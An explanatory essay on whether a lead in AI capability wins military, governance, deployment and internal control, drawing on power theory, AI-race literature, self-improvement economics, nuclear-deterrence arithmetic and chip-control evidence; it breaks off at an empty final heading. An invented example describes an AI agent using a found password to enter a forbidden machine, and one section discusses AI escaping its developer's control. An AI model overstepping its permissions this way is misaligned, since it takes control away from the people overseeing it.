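# Does a lead in AI capability win control over how AI is governed and deployed?

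## What is a capability lead in AI, and what could it win?

A capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the margin, in time or measured performance, by which one developer's or state's best AI systems exceed a rival's. Many governments and companies want such a lead because they expect it to bring control over how everyone else uses the technology. The US government wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in TRT World's *Dominance to dependence*, that "[w]hoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". According to TRT World, leaders in Beijing believe much the same about AI infrastructure.

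Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general AI systems of their time. Their products are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these numbers by training the program on data. The leading American developers mostly keep their parameters private and sell access to their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and alter the model. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) explains that users can download such a model and run it with no connection to the original provider. This makes it harder for the provider to earn money from the model.

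### How to measure a lead

Most people state the lead in months, meaning the time a follower needs to match what the leader's best model can do. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from two or three months, in The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (April), to six to nine months, in Dan Wang's *America and China* (November), an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. The gap may have changed between those dates. The estimates also depend on which two models one compares, on what tasks, and on whether one counts from when the leader finishes a model or from when it releases one.

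Benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding or mathematics, measure a lead in points. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by just 2.7% in March, and that the two countries had swapped first place several times since early 2025, as Business Today reported in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Yet every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to a Foreign Policy article that Minval Politika summarised in *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"). Both claims can be true because the Stanford comparison uses Arena scores, which rank models by which of two answers users prefer, and users can like two models about equally even when one is well ahead on harder work. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular test, a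 problem that SAN raises in *The US is winning the AI race*.

Computing power, or compute, measures the resources a developer has. Wang puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. He also reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generation since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, so these two inputs favor different countries. Spending is a worse guide than either. Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that spending is an input and weak evidence of output, because cost overruns and corruption raise it without adding capability.

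Another measure is deployed systems, the AI that people and machines actually use. China installs industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate, according to Stanford figures that Wilkins cites in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*. The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, though a downloaded model may be used daily or not at all. China's government aims for 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but the Foreign Policy article notes that outsiders can't quite tell what the percentage measures.

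Much of the disagreement comes from measuring at different stages. Compute describes a developer's position before a model exists, benchmarks describe the finished model, and deployment figures describe its use. A country can easily be first at one stage and second at another. Kitchen adds that the relevant comparison depends on the purpose. Only rank matters when the winner takes the whole market, but in other cases the size of the gap matters, or a follower's distance from the frontier. A hospital that wants software to transcribe its doctors' notes has little reason to care who is first if the fourth-best model is good enough.

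### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Students of international politics met this difficulty long before AI. In 1975 Ray Cline, who had been a deputy director of the CIA, published a formula for the power of nations. He added scores for population and territory (C), economy (E) and armed forces (M), and multiplied the sum by scores for strategic purpose (S) and national will (W):

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

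Cline scored the United States at 35 units and the Soviet Union at 67.5. The Soviet collapse sixteen years later makes those numbers look foolish, but David Baldwin had already raised a deeper objection in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Cline treated power as a stock that a country owns, like money in a bank. Money can buy almost anything, but political resources are far harder to convert, or less "fungible" in Baldwin's term. A state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade that ability for the leadership of the developing world. Some resources even become handicaps. Baldwin remarks that nuclear weapons are a hindrance to a country that wants one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General.

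Power can also be defined by outcomes, so that A has power over B when A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Baldwin insists that any such claim must specify whom A is influencing and with respect to what. Omitting these details leads to what he calls the paradox of unrealized power, in which the strong keep losing to the weak. His leading case was the American defeat in Vietnam. Observers tended to blame poor leadership or a lack of will, assuming that the Americans had the right resources but used them badly. Baldwin preferred to say of a country in this position that "he had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were suited to a different kind of contest.

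Measuring power by outcomes also has drawbacks. Outcomes are known only afterwards, and they can lead to odd conclusions. Kitchen observes that few people would conclude from the Vietnam War that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam. He therefore treats power as a capacity, a probability of prevailing in a particular relationship. He compares it to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and the effect depends on the drinker.

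Conversion, in the wide sense that suits AI, means turning an advantage in resources or technology into an outcome its holder wanted. *Measuring National Power* (2005), by Gregory Treverton and Seth Jones of RAND, uses the term more narrowly. It divides state power into three levels: the resources a state has, the national processes that convert them into usable instruments such as combat proficiency, and the outcomes, meaning who prevails in a given case. Treverton and Jones use "conversion" for the second level, while the wider sense covers everything from the first level to the third.

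Baldwin distrusted the idea of conversion because, when a state with every advantage fails, an analyst can always blame bad conversion and never has to admit that the advantages were the wrong ones. He thought that estimates of a state's power should include its chance of successful conversion, along with the values and perceptions of whoever it is trying to influence. For example, a threat to beat a masochist fails however skilfully one delivers it. His warning is fair, and it applies directly to AI. The claim that the United States leads in AI but has failed to convert its lead is empty until someone specifies what the United States wanted, and from whom.

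### Four contests

The things that people hope to win with an AI lead fall into four contests, each with its own opponent.

In the oldest kind of contest, states try to get their way by force or threat. They might use AI to improve cyberattacks or run swarms of drones, but the structure is familiar. When North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, the United States had aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. Baldwin points out that those aircraft may have been irrelevant to rescuing the ship at short notice.

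States are also in a governance contest, a struggle over who sets and enforces the rules for AI. They compete over international technical standards, treaties, and the bodies that write them. Financial Express reported in *The battle for AI hegemony* that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, used the opening of an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to present China as the leader of a new global order for AI, and that China led the creation of a new AI governance body that summer. A state can seek to set the rules even if it trails in AI capability. In late 2023, Just Security's *It's Not Just Technology* ranked the European Union among the leaders in regulation but judged it clearly behind in building AI.

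Governments and developers are in a deployment contest over who decides where an AI system is used, by whom and on what terms. Chinese officials require developers to censor what their models produce, and Just Security noted that this was already limiting Chinese products. Developers have reason to comply. Wang writes that the heads of China's AI laboratories cannot forget how the state turned its regulators on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020.

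The last contest takes place inside an organisation, which has to keep its own AI systems within the limits it has set, whether or not it has a rival. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) repair software on one test server and forbids it to touch any other machine. If the agent finds a password and logs in to another machine to finish the repair, the company has lost control of the agent for as long as it is operating there, even if the repair is good.

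A lead can bring a company very different results, as an invented case shows. A company called Halden builds the best model in the world, nine months ahead of anyone else. Its home government fears that foreign armies will use the model and forbids Halden to sell it abroad, so despite its lead, Halden cannot decide where its model is sold. The government has less success with the next model. It has no staff who could examine it and no law that requires Halden to let inspectors in, so it learns only what Halden chooses to tell it.

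Forty states that cannot buy from Halden adopt a rival country's open-weight model instead. When an international body votes on safety standards, most of them back the rival's draft, which fits the software they already run. The home state's navy uses Halden's model to track submarines so well that a neighbour quietly drops its claim to a disputed island. Inside Halden, the AI agents keep to their permissions. The home state has gained military leverage but lost the contest over international safety rules. It controls Halden's exports but does not know what is in Halden's laboratory. A single verdict on whether it "won the AI race" would hide these differences.

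### From a lead to a win

For a lead to produce a win in any of these contests, four things generally have to hold.

- The lead lasts long enough for its holder to do something with it. Followers have ways of shortening it. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Wang credits it with helping Chinese engineers to stay close behind.
- The holder puts the lead to use. A model that never leaves the laboratory does not improve a factory or an army.
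- Rivals cannot block it. They may resist, raise the cost or build a way round. Kitchen gives the example of American financial sanctions: the United States exploited its central place in the world's payment networks, and other countries began calling for alternative payment systems.
- The holder can direct it. A state needs its companies to act as it wishes, and a company needs the same of its AI systems. Open weights make this harder, because a developer that has published a model cannot switch it off in somebody else's building.

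Suppose an optimist gives each of these four links an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it have held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% figure is made up, but it shows how someone can be confident in every link even though the chance of all four holding is below 50%.

How much each link matters also depends on the contest. A short lead may be enough to win something that is hard to reverse, such as a standard that thousands of firms then build into their products. A state may hardly need to use its advantage if, as Kitchen allows, pointing it out is enough to make the other side give way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects sufficiently advanced AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its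 will on all rivals and keep that position.

### The contenders in late 2026

The United States and China dominate the field. Wang names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the main American laboratories, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi among their Chinese counterparts. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released its K3 model in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight system in the world, according to Financial Express.

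The two governments have somewhat different goals. Osaji argues that China, while still investing in research, prioritizes models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export, on the theory that the dominant power may be the one whose systems the most people use. American policy has focused more on having the best models and denying China the chips to match them. Each side also targets the other's weaknesses. Financial Express, for example, describes Pax Silica, a coalition formed to counter China's hold on critical minerals.

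The United States and China are also talking. President Trump received Xi in Washington in September, and the two were due to meet again in Shenzhen in the week of 16 November. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Liu and Widder expected them to continue their dialogue on AI there.

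## Why might the leader in AI win everything?

Some people who build AI expect the leader to win every contest with its rivals at once. They think the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines such an advantage as one great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

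Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Many versions of the argument start earlier, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which at least matches the most competent people at those tasks.

### The argument in its holders' terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI progress became fast enough. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected the winner's military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, though he hoped the United States would not have to use that advantage. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he thought it could offer China a deal, promising to stay out of Chinese affairs and share the technology's peaceful benefits in return for limits on its spread.

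Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a similar hope for a coalition of democracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wanted them to gain military superiority through AI and perhaps make that advantage durable. The result could be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In his 2026 essays he also worries about whether anyone is ready for such power. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work at machine speed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

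The argument starts with AI systems taking over most AI research, so that progress no longer depends on how many good researchers a laboratory can hire. The first developer to reach this point would pull ahead of the others. It would use the same AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and defences. Then, before anyone caught up, it would disarm its rivals or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes so that nobody could challenge it later.

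In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose any attempt to win this way, but they describe the research step clearly. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million human researchers. They point out that even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

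A speed-up like that can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose a leader reaches this point six months before its rival and then moves ten times as fast. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made what used to be five years of progress, and the rival's AI may be far too weak to compete.

Amadori and colleagues list the military products that believers in this argument expect, including new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, coordinated drone swarms, and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", the only level that fits Bostrom's definition, it would not have to fear even those.

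### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies use AI heavily in their own work. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that can write and edit entire files. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory, counting its AI agents, will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

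A programmer who writes code eight times as fast with AI may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish, so heavy use of AI does not prove that progress will keep accelerating.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement even if nobody added researchers or chips. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and let C be the capability of the AI that results. The acceleration sustains itself when

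ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. The term ε(Ȧ,A) covers ordinary research, in which past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe the AI loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and the AI finds more improvements. These two elasticities are multiplied, so a low value for either weakens the whole loop. In this model, an "intelligence explosion" may not happen even if AI does all the research, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

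Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, but they estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%.

On their figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, the doubling raises it by about half. That is too little to offset the growing difficulty of research, so the next doubling takes longer. At 15% a point, productivity nearly doubles and the pace holds steady. Above 15%, each doubling would be faster than the last.

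The loop does not yet sustain itself on this estimate, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the estimate's calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), the research organisation where Cunningham works, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's figure for its Claude Mythos Preview model was roughly four times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discovery.

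The loop could stall if laboratories don't have enough chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a laboratory's AI already produces ideas faster than its chips can test them, more ideas won't help much. The loop could also stall if data ran short, or if AI got better at tuning algorithms but stayed weak at other parts of research. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

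Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. They built the model around the common observation that agents now contribute to frontier research but take only the low-hanging fruit. One test of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which contributors made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each in computing costs, and the models made only small contributions. That version was hard to improve, since people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

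A strong loop might also fail to help the leader in particular. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that learn from one another, and shows that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the field even when no single organisation could achieve this alone. AI would then advance extremely fast, but the followers would advance with the leader. The leader would pull away only if it kept most of its improvements to itself.

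### Rivals only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They number the levels of AI capability and ask how large a gap dominance would require. An army with level-30 AI might crush an army with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. They find it plausible that very advanced AI would overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but real rivals will keep improving their AI as the leader does.

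Followers can stay close to the leader in several ways. They can distil its model, and if each advance takes more resources than the last, catching up remains easier than moving ahead. They can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a determined effort by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that anyone could reach level four or five within months. A thief would still need the skill and the chips to run and improve the stolen model.

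In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Those models now exist, and the estimated American lead over China is still a matter of months. The prediction has not come true so far, but it still could, because it also covered later generations of models.

The leader might win everything if an intelligence explosion opened a gap too quickly for rivals to close by copying or theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which criticizes racing but accepts its assumptions to see where they lead, argues that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in military capability, big enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If capability grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and interfere.

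### What it takes to defeat a second strike

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Katzke and Futerman explain why it is so hard to eliminate. The United States might win an all-out war with China, they write, but it would not risk losing a major American city to do so. An attacker who destroys almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons has therefore still failed if the remaining few can reach a city.

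Nuclear states protect their weapons with this in mind. Submarines hide in the ocean, vehicles move missiles around on land, and commanders work from bunkers that can survive a nearby explosion. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems" so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

To defeat the submarines, an attacker would have to find every one at sea and track it until a weapon arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "transparent ocean". A single missed submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker would also have to tell the mobile launchers from any decoys and hit them before they moved.

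An attacker who targets the command system instead must block every route an order to retaliate could take, or deceive the people who would send it. But a state can tell its submarine crews in advance what to do if they lose contact, and cutting communications might then set off the retaliation it was supposed to prevent.

The attack would have to be nearly perfect to destroy every launcher. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. On average, five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. If the attacker has a 99% chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only 37%. Raising that to about 90% requires a 99.9% chance against each launcher.

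These invented figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker that found one flaw in the software of all 100 would do much better, so a cyberattack may be more dangerous than a better way of finding launchers. But the attacker could not rehearse the cyberattack on the real target, and it would have to be nearly sure of success before risking retaliation against its cities.

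Missile defence could deal with a few surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s, which was expensive and never came close to providing a complete shield. Robot factories might change that, but they would take time to build and rivals might well notice them.

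Hendrycks and colleagues list "superweapons" as possibilities, and none of this shows whether AI could deliver them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite several sceptical scholars, including Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Coates concludes that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage.

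A failed or imaginary breakthrough could still be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a government believes its rival can find its missiles, it may put the missiles on hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as an attack. AI could then make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone an advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to act first. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma this creates for the leader. If spies can get into its project, rivals can keep pace by stealing the results, but if the project is secure, rivals may attack it because they have no other way to avoid defeat. The leader could escape this dilemma if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would not need to race them. It could also try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and people involved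 would make that difficult. Rivals might hold back from attacking if they thought they could win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues build a strategy on this threat. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War. A state that sought AI dominance would expect rivals to disable its project before it finished. Rivals might spy first, then bribe or blackmail an insider to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort they could fire missiles. Burying the data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

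MAIM would stop the leader from winning everything even if the rest of the dominance argument were true. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that states could make it more stable by agreeing on which acts would bring which response, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

Critics question whether the threat would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without giant data centres, which may leave no obvious target. Cybersecurity could also improve until sabotage stopped working. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government with bad intelligence might fire them at the wrong building. The threat also deters only if everyone believes it, and in a crisis someone may not know about it.

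*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that MAIM needs data centres secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage. Frontier training now uses many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it easier to watch and sabotage, but that could change.

MAIM also doesn't have to work perfectly to matter, because a rival that delays the leader by a year gains a year to catch up. But the sabotage might start the war it was meant to prevent, and neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor their critics can say how likely that is.

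### A leader that cannot control its AI

The leader might outpace every human rival but lose control of its own AI, and with it the decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should worry about it more than other people do. An AI that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner. The advantage also depends on a sudden leap in capability, which would leave the developer very little time to check whether its safety methods still worked on a much stronger system.

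Believers in the advantage mostly assume that developers will solve this problem, and they have some grounds for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and that AI may eventually do much of the safety research itself. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, however, regard loss of control as the default outcome if someone builds superintelligence soon.

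A government might build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, so it builds the system. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

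Advocates of racing usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of winning change these payoffs. Besides war and loss of control, they cite the danger that whoever runs the project could seize power at home. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

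Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma, but their numbers make a weaker case for holding back. At one stage of their argument, a state scores 3 whether it races alone or both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state that thinks its rival might race should race too. Their case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival much less likely to race. The main difference between the two sets of numbers is how bad it would be to win alone, and nobody can measure that in advance.

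### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

If fear of a decisive advantage could start a war, a leader may want to convince its rivals that it would not use one against them. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could do this. They focus on "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival.

One problem is that a promise the leading country makes today has to hold after it becomes vastly more powerful. Countries usually keep promises partly because they will need one another's cooperation later, and a country with a decisive advantage might not need anyone's. A rival that trusts the current president may also worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them.

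Spending money to show good faith does not help much. An aggressive state has even more to gain by waiting than a peaceful one, so it would pay just as readily to avoid a preventive attack. Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that the leader would get back only if it kept its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than domination, and it is hard to think of anything that is.

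The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or lack the necessary skills. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed in another data centre. An AI that helped only with civilian science might still produce discoveries that the armed forces could use.

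Private companies make it even harder to reassure other governments. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that fears both the White House and a California AI laboratory may not be reassured by a pledge from only one of them.

Patell and Guest become more hopeful when they stop assuming that rivals are certain of the worst. A real government would probably doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Reassurance then only has to lower the rival's fear enough to make a preventive war seem not worth the risk, and only has to last until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

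## How long do AI leads last, and can a leader spend one on safety?

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, the longest lead of any AI model. The next-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and The Decoder gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks.

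The seven-week figure is for how long a single model leads. A developer can lead for longer if its own next model takes the top place, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. A country's lead can last longer still, because the top place often passes from one American company to another.

The American lead over China is roughly six months, judging by the scores Epoch AI publishes for individual models. Among Chinese models released by mid-June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the highest score, 153.2. It came out on 19 May, almost exactly six months after Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4. The gap in points gives a similar estimate. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, about eight points more than the Alibaba model, and the best American scores had been rising by about eight points every six months. Six months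 is at the bottom of Dan Wang's range of six to nine months and well above The Cipher Brief's estimate of two or three.

Measured the same way, open-weight models were five to seven months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June. By then, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model nearly as good as the world's best the previous November.

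These estimates are imprecise. Epoch's error range for Qwen3.7-Max is 150.8 to 160.4, which slightly overlaps the range for GPT-5.5 Pro. Release dates can also understate a company's lead, for example if it keeps its best model to itself for three months.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose we measure capability by a quantity that doubles every D months, such as the length of the programming jobs a model can finish without help. If the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

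| Time for capability to double | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

Two people who agree that the United States is six months ahead can therefore disagree about whether the lead matters if they expect AI to progress at different speeds. If capability doubles once a year, American models are 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones, and a Chinese company might make up for that with a lower price. If AI speeds up AI research until capability doubles every month, American models are 64 times as capable.

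The formula assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind. If only the leader speeds up, the capability gap grows faster than the table shows, and if the follower can copy the leader's work, L shrinks. A model that can finish programming jobs 16 times as long also does not necessarily give a government 16 times as much of anything else it wants, such as military equipment.

A four-month lead gives the leader four months to build a factory, train a crew or win over an ally, however fast AI capability doubles. But fast progress makes those months less useful to people who test models for dangerous behaviour. If capability doubles every month instead of every four months, they have to understand four doublings instead of one before the rival reaches the leader's current level.

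### How a lead leaks away

Some developers give their work away, and others lose it to leaks and breaches. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models, the large general models on which others build, as open source in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and outsiders soon built a family of models on it. A breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its AI development.

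People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. About a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year, according to a 2024 report that Abiri cites. A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from sharing a particular secret, but the researcher will still remember which kinds of experiment tend to fail.

Distillation is hard to prevent because the leader sells its model's outputs. Rivals can buy them too, unless the leader can tell rivals apart from ordinary customers.

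Abiri also stresses falling costs. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. This explains how followers cheaply match older frontier models, but it explains less well how they stay close to the current frontier, because the leader can use the same savings to train a bigger model.

### What chip controls have done

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to slow China down. The policy is expensive for American companies. In May 2025, the chip designer Nvidia expected new restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

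Abiri doubts that the export controls can preserve a lead. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, used cloud services to get round the rules and worked harder to develop their own chips. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 using restricted chips. Its training reportedly cost $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The study is weak evidence about AI leads, because patent counts don't measure whether a Chinese laboratory can get enough chips to train a frontier model.

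DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

It is hard to say how much of that delay the controls caused. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have caught up by now, or they might have had less reason to learn to use chips efficiently. The controls restrict hardware, while leaks mostly spread ideas, so the controls may plausibly have helped keep a gap of several months open without widening it.

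### Can anyone count on a lead?

Abiri mainly argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured its lead. He argues that the lead will not last long enough to justify the delay. On the Arena rankings, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though American private investment in AI was almost twelve times China's in 2024.

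People who expect a lead to last point to the size of the investments needed, such as a proposed data centre that could cost $100 billion. They also cite chip controls and customers' reluctance to switch. A company whose staff write, calculate and keep records in software with one model built in may not want to replace it all when a slightly better model appears.

Some of the figures Abiri uses exaggerate how quickly the gap closed. During 2024, the American advantage on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. But the gap between the best models has to shrink as they approach full marks, even if one is much better at harder work. The Arena gap also stopped shrinking, and stood at 2.7% in March 2026.

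A bigger problem is that Abiri's evidence shows only that each advantage is short-lived. A leader can lose every advantage within months and still stay ahead by getting the next one first, as American developers have done since 2023. A six-month lead that the leader keeps renewing is durable for an air force that always wants the newest model. But if the worry is that terrorists will use a model that can help design a pathogen, the lead delays that danger by only six months, whoever is ahead by then.

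Abiri accepts that sacrificing regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His argument therefore depends partly on the doubling time in the table, and partly on how long safety measures would delay a leader. He thinks opponents of regulation overstate that delay, but his own examples are mixed. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it, as long as the whole American lead in Epoch's scores. Regulators cleared most later Chinese models within weeks, once companies knew what documents to file. A leader can easily keep its lead through a delay of a few weeks, but may lose it by spending six months on safety while its rival spends none.

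### How much safety a lead can buy

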